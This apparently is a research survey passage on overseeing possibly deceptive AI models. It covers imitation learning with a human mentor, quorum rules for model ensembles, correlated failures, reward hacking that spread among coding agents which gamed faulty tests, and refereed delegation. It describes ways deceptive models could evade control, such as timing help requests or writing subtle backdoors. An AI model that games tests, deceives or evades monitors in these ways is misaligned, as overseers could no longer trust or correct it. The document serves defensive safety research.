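The overseer can raise the right candidate's weight by having the human make many decisions before the imitator starts. Most wrong candidates soon mispredict these decisions and lose weight. But deceptive candidates predict them correctly, so the training does not remove them. The outcome depends on how much weight they have relative to the right candidate.

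Christiano and Cohen disagreed about whether the right candidate would be simpler than a deceptive one. In the standard version of the method, a candidate's prior weight halves for each extra bit needed to describe it. Christiano thought the right candidate might easily need 100 more bits than a deceptive one, which would give the deceptive one about 10³⁰ times as much prior weight. Cohen guessed that the right candidate would be simpler, because a deceptive one has to work out both what the human would do and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Neither had evidence from real models, and how often the method has to ask the human depends heavily on who is right.

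It is also a strong assumption that the candidates include an exact model of the human. Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) points out that even a brain with 100 neurons, each with ten possible settings, would require 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Cohen replies that an imitator can be larger than the human it models, so nothing rules out an exact model in principle. Cohen and colleagues accept that in practice there will always be some mismatch. They think a close approximation would plausibly be enough, but have not proved it.

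### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar inputs

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) base the decision to ask on how unfamiliar an input is. They avoid Bayesian inference, which Cohen and colleagues' imitator uses to update its weights, because it becomes intractable in complex environments. In their model, an agent receives T inputs in turn and either acts on each one or asks a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the agent's chance of surviving all T steps. The agent never observes these chances, only what the mentor does when asked, and the mentor does not have to be perfect.

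To learn from so little, the agent relies on the assumption that similar situations call for similar actions. If the mentor would choose an action for input x′, taking that action for a nearby input x adds a risk of at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of inputs on which the agent asks the mentor falls to zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action that reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

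The result improves if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues combine a standard learning algorithm, which keeps a weight for each candidate way of acting, with a rule for when to ask the mentor. Before acting, the agent looks for a similar input on which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and it asks the mentor if it finds none. As T grows, both the share of inputs on which the agent asks and the total risk beyond the mentor's own fall to zero.

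The cost depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. The number of queries grows in proportion to

T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. For a million inputs, this comes to 100,000 queries if n is 1 but about 720,000 if n is 10. A computer program would need many more dimensions than that, so the agent would hardly ever act alone. Similarity is also a weak safeguard against backdoors, since a program with a backdoor can look almost identical to one that the mentor approved. The method would suit a robot with a few sensors much better than an overseer of AI-written code.

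### Training produces one model

Developers train a language model by adjusting a single network until it predicts well, not by keeping a weighted set of candidates. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, objected on these grounds that Cohen's post assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect reasoner. Hubinger withdrew the comment after Rohin Shah explained that the weighting stands for the training process, which can still select a deceptive model. But Shah agreed that the algorithm mostly does not address what makes the problem hard in practice. Christiano expected efficient methods to run one candidate most of the time, so running many could multiply the compute needed.

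Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, who invented the algorithm, call it intractable in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) and note that no leading language model is trained this way. They suggest that an ensemble could approximate the kept set, but they are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility.

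They also give a good reason to want such a model. An ordinary imitator averages over its candidates, so it gives some probability to things the human would never do, because it can't rule them out. A system that seeks reward can exploit this. In their experiment, an AI "teacher" earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, while a constraint kept it close to Mixtral, a model that imitates human text. The teacher learned to say nothing, the student said nothing back, and the scoring program rated the silence as neutral, which was good enough. Real teachers almost never stay silent like this, but Mixtral gave silence enough probability to get past the constraint. Using the lowest probability any candidate assigns, instead of the average, would prevent this, provided the right candidate was in the set.

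Demski describes a cruder version that developers could build today. They train a model 100 times with different settings, release an output only if all 100 agree, and otherwise ask a human and discard the models that were wrong. This costs about 100 times as much as running one model. If each training run had a 10% chance of producing a safe model, about ten runs might be enough, but at 0.01% it would take about 10,000. These estimates depend on the runs succeeding or failing independently, which Demski doubts. An honest model also has to be right every time, since a single mistake removes it. In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's method, a poor prediction usually lowers a candidate's weight without eliminating it.

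The overhead might be unnecessary if training seldom produced deceptive imitators. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that training would not produce them. No human has taken control of all humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating humans very badly. To pass training, a deceptive imitator would also need a part that works out what the human would do, and its scheming part would only approve the result. Cohen and Hutter expect training to put the scheming part to better use or replace it with something simpler.

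This argument is reasonable for pure imitators, but it does not cover the further training with rewards that developers usually give leading models. It also concerns human extinction rather than backdoors. Some humans write backdoors, so a faithful imitation of human programmers in general could write them too.

### How well humans can judge

All these guarantees compare the system with the human who answers its queries. If that human can't recognize a backdoor, the right candidate will correctly predict that the human will approve it, and the imitator will learn to approve it without asking. Wrong answers from the human can also reduce the weight of good candidates.

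*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on how reliable expert judgement is for difficult questions about AI. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by a Claude model. They first worked alone, then revised their scores after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers outside the pair. Guessing would give about 50%.

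| Judgements counted | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion, all | 53% |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% |
| After discussion, all | 49% |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% |
| Final set: strong confidence and a clear gap in scores | 77% |

Discussion helped only when the researchers also said they were confident. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues also tested AI models on the final set, and the best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Replacing the human with a model would therefore not solve the problem for questions like these.

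An overseer could ask two people to discuss each query and act only if they were confident, but this would leave many queries unanswered. The 77% figure comes from 92 pairs selected because the preference was clear. An overseer can't select only clear cases, because the imitator sends the human the queries on which plausible candidates disagree, and these are likely to be harder than average.

However, choosing between research proposals is close to a worst case, because there is no answer that anyone can check. Whether a program has a backdoor is a matter of fact, and a reviewer with enough time can run tests. The study also measured agreement, and two experts can agree on a wrong answer.

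The imitator can accurately imitate an inconsistent human, but its decisions may then protect the overseer no better than a coin toss. If the human approves half of a certain kind of request more or less at random, the right candidate gives approval a probability of 0.5. In time the imitator will approve about half of these requests without asking the human.

### When many systems wait at once

Asking can itself be dangerous, because a deceptive model that can't control an action can still control when the system asks for help. Demski considers this the biggest flaw in the approach. The model could make a self-driving car ask in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre, or when the human is likely to answer poorly. Developers can't avoid this by keeping the system somewhere safe until it finishes learning, since there is no computable limit on how long that might take. The method is therefore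 much better suited to tasks where a delay does little harm, such as reviewing code before release, than to driving.

A delay that is harmless for one system may do harm when thousands stop at once. Christiano asked whether all the well-behaved systems might block at the same time. Copies of one imitator hold the same candidates, so one deceptive candidate could stop them all. If 10,000 copies each sent a query that took five minutes to answer, one reviewer would need about 833 hours to clear them. Cohen expects many deceptive candidates to choose the same moments, because they have much more to gain at some moments than at others. The human would then have to step in on fewer separate occasions, but more of the queries would come when a halt does the most harm.

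Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, suggested in reply to Christiano that people could start with a single AI project, rather than a world full of such systems, and have it research how to organize the rest. That avoids the problem for a while, but companies already run many copies of the same model.

Sharing the weights between copies would help more. When a human's answer to one copy exposes a deceptive candidate, every copy can drop that candidate, and those that stopped only because of it can continue without querying a human themselves. One answer might then let thousands of copies continue, as long as all of them could safely wait for it.

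## Whether deceptive models fail together

A vote among seven models is safe if at most three are deceptive, but the overseer needs some reason to believe that no more than three are. The usual reason is that each model is unlikely to be deceptive, so four deceptive models at once would be very unlikely. Sceptics reply that this assumes each model's chance of being deceptive is independent of the others'. Developers train their models in similar ways and on much of the same text, so a single flaw in that training could make every model deceptive, and an assumed limit of three would then offer little assurance.

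### What a shared flaw does to a majority

Suppose each of seven models is deceptive with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that at least four are deceptive is

35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ = 0.27%.

Now add a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes all seven deceptive. In the other 95% of cases nothing changes, so the chance of a deceptive majority becomes

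0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0027 = 5.3%.

That is about 19 times as high, and extra models hardly reduce it.

| Models | Deceptive majority, independent models | Deceptive majority, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 5.3% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 5.003% |

The last column never falls below 5%, because if the flaw exists, every model the overseer adds has it too. Cutting the chance of the flaw from 5% to 4% would help a seven-model ensemble more than adding any number of models.

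Some kinds of correlation create no such floor. *Odds Law* (2026) considers models that all become less reliable in certain situations. If each model is still right more than half the time in every situation, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the ensemble grows, though more slowly. The floor comes from situations in which the models are more likely to be wrong than right, and it equals the probability of being in one. A shared flaw that makes models deceptive creates this kind of situation.

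Milder correlation still wastes votes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two models, n models give about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, a thousand models are worth about ten. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models had a correlation of about 0.52, which made them worth 1.6.

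*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) objects that classical fault tolerance assumes independent failures, an assumption that is unsafe for language models. The theorems require only that at most f members are faulty, whatever causes the faults. Independence matters when someone has to justify a value for f.

### Listing the models that may fail together

A flaw may also affect only some of the models, such as those built on one base model. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) develops a theory for this case, applied to data stored on many servers. It replaces the number f with a list of fail-prone sets, each containing servers that may all fail at the same time. Servers in the same building, or with identical hardware and software, might belong to the same set. The theory assumes that all the servers faulty at any one time belong to a single set on the list.

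Limiting the number of deceptive models is a special case of listing which sets of models may be deceptive together. Allowing any three of seven models to be deceptive is equivalent to listing all 35 possible sets of three.

For an outside reader who collects every model's vote, a safe and live rule exists exactly when no two sets on the list cover the whole ensemble. Suppose two sets, P and Q, do cover it, and all the models in Q reject an action that all the other models approve. The action may be good and the models in Q lying, in which case the reader should approve it. But the approving models all belong to P, so the action may instead be bad and the models in P faulty, in which case the reader should reject it. The votes are the same in both cases, so no rule can get both right.

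If no two sets on the list together cover the ensemble, the reader can approve an action exactly when no single set on the list contains all the models that approve it. A bad action then does not pass, because only faulty models approve it and one set contains them all. A good action passes, because all the honest models approve it and no single set contains them all. If one did, that set and the set containing the faulty models would together cover the ensemble.

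When the members must agree among themselves, no three sets on the list may together cover the ensemble. This condition follows from a result about joint computation among people who don't trust one another, in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (Hirt and Maurer, 2000). *Efficient Byzantine agreement secure against general adversaries* (Fitzi and Maurer, 1998) gives a protocol that needs only a practical number of messages, even when the list of sets is extremely long. If the list contains every set of f members, the two-set condition becomes n ≥ 2f + 1 and the three-set condition becomes n ≥ 3f + 1, the same limits as before.

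(Malkhi and Reiter's own problem was harder in one respect, because honest servers could hold out-of-date values. For unsigned data, they needed a list in which no four sets cover the servers. An overseer who asks every model a fresh question avoids this.)

The advantage over counting appears when groups differ in size. Suppose nine models come from three families, with five in family A and two each in families B and C. The overseer expects at most one family to be deceptive at a time.

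| Deceptive family | Most approvals a bad action can get | Fewest approvals a good action can get |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, all from A | 4, from B and C |
| B | 2, all from B | 7, from A and C |
| C | 2, all from C | 7, from A and B |

A majority vote needs five approvals, so family A can pass a bad action by itself. Requiring six would prevent that but would let family A block every good action. No other number works either, because a bad action can get five approvals while a good one may get only four.

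The overseer can instead require approval from at least two families. A bad action then fails because all its approvals come from one family, and a good action passes because two honest families approve it. If each family has an independent 10% chance of being deceptive, the majority vote is at risk 10% of the time and the two-family rule 2.8% of the time. The first table shows the same figures for one model and for three models. Under a majority vote, the other four models add no protection against deception by family A.

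The nine models could not guarantee agreement among themselves without signatures or a reliable deadline, because every model belongs to one of three families. The families are in the same position as the three generals, and guaranteeing agreement under these conditions would require a fourth family.

Honest mistakes weaken the two-family rule as they weakened majority voting. If family A is deceptive and the other four models err independently 10% of the time, 34% of bad actions pass, the same as for a majority vote among seven models with three deceptive ones. With three families of three, where a family's approval requires two of its models, only 5.5% would pass when one family is deceptive. But if models in the same family always made the same mistakes, 19% would pass under either arrangement.

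Researchers have started to build rules of this kind. *Hidden Clones* (2026) gives each family one vote when models answer questions about images, and notes that the benefit disappears if all the families are the same size. In He and Yu's new system, models from different families review changes to cloud infrastructure. Unless tests show otherwise, the software treats failures within a family as highly or even perfectly correlated. In their test scenarios, a single reviewer approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. The panel also weighted votes and gave some reviewers a veto, so mixing families may explain only part of the improvement.

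Models from different families can still fail together if they all read the same forged document, so *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) recommends counting independent sources of evidence instead of votes.

### Evidence that models share mistakes

A list of fail-prone sets is useful only if it is correct, and engineers have misjudged independence before. One way to make software more reliable is to have separate teams write the same program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. This assumes that independently written programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on them. The individual versions were very reliable, but several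 failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict, even though the programmers had worked separately.

Programs written by language models have the same problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models. Each gained more when combined with different models than with copies of itself, but no combination was more reliable than the strongest single model. Varying the programming language or the prompt helped comparatively little. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment, in which a three-way majority vote cut average failures in agent-written programs from about 387 to 131.

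Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
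| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem a little, because some wrong answers are more tempting and would attract even unrelated models. But models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after allowing for company and architecture.

An overseer who groups models by company can therefore separate some that belong in the same fail-prone set. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

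Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether models become more alike as they improve. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. With independent errors, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed that level by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar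 mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the difference.

This also affects models that review other models' work. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B marked answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller, related Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate. All nine judges in the study favoured models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. This correlation does not establish the cause, but it is a good reason not to let closely related models review each other's code.

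Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. But an overseer can't just rely on the most accurate model, because that model may be deceptive.

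Multiple-choice tests may also undercount the questions that every model gets wrong, since a model can guess correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems without answer options. All the models failed on the same 17 (5.2%) of the 330 problems that every model attempted. Chen also gave models the same 79 science questions in two formats. At least one model got each question right in multiple-choice form, but every model got the same ten wrong when the models had to write their own answers. Plans and programs are more like written answers than multiple-choice ones.

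To find this kind of floor, an overseer has to test the whole ensemble on the same cases, because comparing models two at a time can't reveal it. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on one question in eight. Now suppose that all three are wrong on a quarter of questions, and that on each remaining quarter a different model is the only one wrong. Each model is still wrong half the time, and each pair is still wrong together a quarter of the time, but all three are wrong together twice as often. On the mathematics problems, a statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3% of problems, less than half the real figure.

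### From shared mistakes to shared deception

These studies measure mistakes, which can be counted because the questions have known answers. Researchers cannot count deceptive models this way, because a deceptive model can pass the test. The 5% chance of a shared flaw in the first calculation is an assumption, and Chen's figure for mathematics is close to it only by coincidence.

The argument that deception would also be shared rests mostly on common causes. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, companies train on overlapping public text, build new models from the same base models or from other models' outputs, and test them on the same benchmarks. If some part of this process rewards models for hiding what they are doing, it could do so at several companies. Similar mistakes are also weak evidence of similar internal mechanisms, as Goel and colleagues point out.

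But models can make the same mistakes without sharing a flaw, because some questions are hard for everyone, as Knight and Leveson's programmers may have found. Deception also requires a goal, and two deceptive models may have different goals. A model trying to insert a backdoor gains nothing from one trying only to leak a file, unless they agree to help each other. Counting both towards f for any single action may therefore be too cautious. However, models with a common base could easily share a goal, so this argument is weaker for them.

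The fact that two models make different mistakes does not show that they would deceive independently. One might be weak at law and the other at mathematics, while the same kind of training has taught both to deceive. An overseer can test for shared mistakes to find signs that two models are closely related, but can't use those tests to rule out that they would deceive together.

### Cheating that spreads during use

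The calculations so far also treat the number of deceptive models as fixed once the ensemble starts work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that one kind of misbehaviour can spread from agent to agent. Vaid ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to tailor code to the test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

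Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. The share was 94% among agents that saw a shared file in which a teammate's cheat was marked as accepted by an automatic check, and 4% among agents that saw only honest work.

In a group of seven agents, these rates give very different chances of a cheating majority. If each agent cheats independently with probability 0.07, at least four cheat only 0.07% of the time. If one agent has already had a cheat accepted and each of the other six then cheats with probability 0.94, a cheating majority is almost certain. An overseer who tested the agents one at a time would therefore badly underestimate f.

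In one experiment, an AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated themselves. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents that did not receive this sentence. An ordinary sentence in a shared prompt can therefore cause many agents to fail together.

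Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Cheating was more common among agents with a cheating neighbour (44%) than among the rest (2%). Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12%.

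The agents in these experiments were not deceptive in the sense that matters most here, because their cheating was visible in their code and they were not waiting for a valuable opportunity. They also cheated less when they could no longer see the example. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

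Isolating models while they vote prevents them from copying one another's votes, but agents that share a code repository can still see one another's work. An overseer could start fresh conversations often and, as Vaid suggests, mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has shown that a hidden intention to deceive would spread in the same way.

The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an older Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5. But if some models resist a behaviour that others copy, a mixed group could slow its spread.

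### When mixing models helps

Supporters of ensembles reply to the sceptics that developers can engineer diversity by combining models from different companies, using different training methods, and requiring approvals from several model families. The evidence on shared mistakes suggests that different models help more than different prompts. Chen also found that three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best model by about 2.7 percentage points on one test. But when the models differed in quality, voting usually did worse than the best model.

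For deception, the benefit depends on how many honest models it takes to prevent harm. Suppose the models' shared training pushes them all toward deception with probability p, and toward honesty otherwise. Each model then departs from that tendency independently with probability ε. Copies of one model have ε = 0, and a more varied ensemble has a higher ε. The table gives the results for seven models with p = 0.1.

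| ε | All seven deceptive | At least four deceptive | At least one deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 10.2% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 20% | 93% |

Variety helps a lot if one honest model can prevent the harm, for instance by pointing out a backdoor that a human can then confirm, because only the first column of results matters in that case. It makes things much worse if one deceptive model can cause the harm alone, for instance by leaking a password that every model can read, because then the last column matters. For a majority vote, variety does not help in this example and eventually does harm.

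The same trade-off holds for large ensembles. Let x be the share of models that are deceptive, and suppose the chance of disaster is proportional to x^η, where a higher η means that a few deceptive models can do less damage on their own. A little more variety then reduces the danger when

p(1 − ε)^(η − 1) > (1 − p)ε^(η − 1).

If η is 1, so that each deceptive model adds the same amount of danger, variety helps only when p is above one half. If η is 2, it helps when ε is below p. With η at 2 and p at 0.1, the best choice is ε = 0.1, which lowers the danger by only a tenth compared with using copies.

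The result for majority voting assumes that variety makes each model less trustworthy as well as less correlated with the others, which an overseer may be able to avoid. When ε rises from 0 to 0.3, each model's chance of being deceptive rises from 10% to 34%, because honest training is the more likely starting point and a departure from it means deception. If the overseer could find seven independent models that were each 10% likely to be deceptive, the chance of a deceptive majority would fall from 10% to 0.27%. An overseer who relies on a majority should therefore add a different model only if it is nearly as trustworthy as those already in the ensemble.

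## What a single trusted model can guarantee

If a shared flaw can make most of an ensemble deceptive, the overseer may be able to count on only one model being honest. Then f = n − 1, which is far more deceptive models than voting or the median can tolerate. What one honest model can still guarantee depends on whether the overseer knows which model it is and whether anyone can check the answers.

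### When nobody knows which model is honest

A safe approval rule must require more approvals than there are deceptive models. If all but one of the n models are deceptive (f = n − 1), it must require all n approvals. For example, if six of seven models are deceptive, all six can approve a bad action, but the honest model's refusal blocks it. Consensus sampling with s = 1 gives similar protection for free-form text.

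In exchange, the ensemble loses liveness, because any one of the six can block every good action unless a human settles the disagreements. How much time the human spends on this depends on when the deceptive models misbehave.

Requiring unanimous approval sends many good actions to the human even when no model is deceptive. If seven honest models each reject a good action 10% of the time, independently, 52% of good actions will get at least one rejection, and the human will have to decide them.

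The honest model's mistakes also limit safety. If the only honest model misses 10% of bad actions, the other six can approve those too, and the human overseer sees no disagreement. Since the overseer doesn't know which of the seven models is honest, the safe assumption is that it's the one that misses the most bad actions.

### Picking from a short list

When seven models give estimates or plans instead of votes, and one of the models is honest, the overseer has a list of seven answers, at least one of them honest. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied the same situation in statistics, where a fraction α of a dataset is real and an adversary may have invented the rest.

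If α is a half or less, the data alone may not be enough to determine the answer. For example, the fake half could be a copy of the real half with every value shifted by the same large amount, and nothing would indicate which half was real. However, an algorithm for list-decodable learning can still return a short list of candidates with at least one close to the truth.

The list needs only about 1/α candidates. Fake data that resemble the real data can't move the estimate far, and fake data that look very different end up in separate groups. A fake group has to be about as large as the real one to be equally plausible, and there is room for only about 1/α groups of that size. If 200 of 1,000 measurements are real, the list needs about five candidates. The candidates get less accurate as α falls. When the algorithm estimates a mean, its error bound grows roughly as 1/√α, so it roughly doubles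 when the real share drops from 20% to 5%.

A few verified data points can then identify the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues expect about log(m) of them to be enough for m candidates. If each verified point has an independent 50% chance of exposing any given wrong candidate, a wrong candidate survives ten points with probability 1/1,024. With five candidates, the chance that any wrong one survives is then below 0.4%. A thousand candidates would need only eight more points to keep the chance that low. But verification can't improve the candidates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, so the final answers were inaccurate too.

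An overseer could use this approach if the models commit to their answers before the check. For example, each model might submit a program that scores code for risk, and the overseer could test the programs on a few cases with known answers. This is much safer than using the same cases to choose a model to trust, because the programs can't change after the test. But a program could still be right on all ordinary code and wrong about one rare kind of backdoor, which a few test cases would almost certainly miss.

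### When the trusted model is known but weaker

An overseer may know that one model is trustworthy but less capable than the rest. This restores liveness, because the trusted model can decide alone and the others can't block it. But if it decides alone, the overseer gets no benefit from the stronger models. The difficulty is using their abilities without letting them mislead the trusted model.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, tackled this problem in federated learning. The server collects a small clean dataset, typically 100 examples, and calculates its own update g₀ from it. It then gives each machine's update gᵢ a trust score based on its direction:

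trust score = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)).

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server rescales every update to the length of its own update, so that no machine can dominate the average by sending a huge one. It then averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0).

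| Sender | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest machine | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Attacker 1 | (−10, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Attacker 2 | (30, −40) | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |

The weighted average is (0.71, 0). Attacker 1 has no influence, but Attacker 2 cancels the honest machine's change to the second parameter. The server couldn't prevent this because its own data gave no indication of how that parameter should change.

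In one experiment, 100 machines, 20 of them malicious, learned to recognize handwritten digits. Training on the server's 100 examples alone gave an error rate of 21%. With FLTrust, the error rate was 5% without an attack and 6% under an attack designed to defeat FLTrust. The same attack raised the median's error rate to 90%, which is no better than guessing. On this task, FLTrust still worked when 90% of the machines were malicious.

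A weak trusted source therefore gained a lot from machines it had no reason to trust, but the theory doesn't guarantee this gain. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the error that holds for any number of malicious machines, so it can't rely on help from any of them. The limit depends on how good the server's own updates are, and its main term shrinks only with the square root of the number of clean examples, so halving that term takes four times as much data.

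The clean data must also be representative. The next table shows what happened when too many of the server's examples were pictures of a single digit.

| Share of examples showing one digit | Error without an attack | Error under the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 6% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

The 80% row is the most worrying. The system seemed to work fairly well while all participants cooperated, but it could no longer resist an attack. An overseer who tested it only with honest participants would have had little warning.

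The same weakness would affect a small trusted model that reviews the work of larger ones. If it catches 60% of backdoors in a test, deceptive models could get more than 40% past it by writing only subtle ones. Adding untrusted reviewers doesn't guarantee improvement if they are all deceptive. But if one of them is honest, it can point the trusted model to the line that contains the backdoor, and checking one line is much easier than searching a whole program.

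### Finding one disputed step

Pointing to an error works best when the question is what a long computation outputs. Suppose a client pays two servers to run the same program, and they report different results. The client lacks the computing resources to rerun it. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows that the client can still find the correct result if at least one server is honest, even without knowing which one. The method is known by the title of the 2013 journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation*.

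The servers agree on the program and its starting state but not on the final state, so at some step they must have started from the same state and reached different ones. A referee, who can be the client, finds such a step by binary search.

Suppose the program has 1,024 steps and the dishonest server's states are false from step 700 onwards. The referee first asks both servers for the state after step 512. They agree, so the referee searches the second half. It would have searched the first half if they had disagreed. Each round halves the range, and since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, ten rounds leave only step 700.

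| Round | Step the referee asks about | Servers agree | Steps left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

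The referee then runs step 700 from the state both servers gave for step 699, and rejects the server whose result is wrong. A program with a million steps would need only 20 rounds.

The dishonest server can choose where it loses by lying during the search, but it can't avoid losing. The honest server always gives the true state, so any state on which the two agree is true. The search ends at a step that starts from an agreed state and leads to a disputed one, and the honest server's result for that step is correct.

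A state may include a computer's whole memory, so the servers instead send a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint. It is practically impossible to find two states with the same hash. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes how a referee can check the last step using only hashes and a log of the memory that the step read or changed. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype, Quin, that handled ordinary Windows programs.

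The method extends to seven servers of which only one is honest. The referee settles one dispute at a time, and the honest server wins every dispute it is in. Each dispute eliminates at least one server, so six are enough. If the referee also sets deadlines and counts silence as a loss, the method provides both safety and liveness at f = n − 1. Voting can't do this, but the referee can because it checks a step directly instead of counting opinions.

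### What refereed delegation can check in AI

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to training and running neural networks. The referee first finds the training step at which two servers diverged, then the single operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

The honest servers have to reproduce each other's results bit for bit. This is hard because computers round their intermediate results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, which slowed a small Llama model by about 60%. The main alternative, a cryptographic proof from a single server, takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

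Verde could help an overseer confirm that a company ran the model it promised to run. It can't establish that the model is honest, since a deceptive model's arithmetic may be correct. It also can't settle a disagreement between two models about whether some code is safe. Verde's servers must agree in advance on a starting state and a rule for getting from each state to the next, as *Dave* (2024) specifies for a similar system, but two models that reason differently don't share such a rule.

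The honest participant must also be paying attention. Some blockchain systems accept a result unless somebody disputes it, and *Looking for Attention* (2025) observes that they depend on at least one honest participant who watches diligently. If every server is dishonest, the referee may eliminate all but one and accept a false result from the last. If they all give the same false result, no dispute arises.

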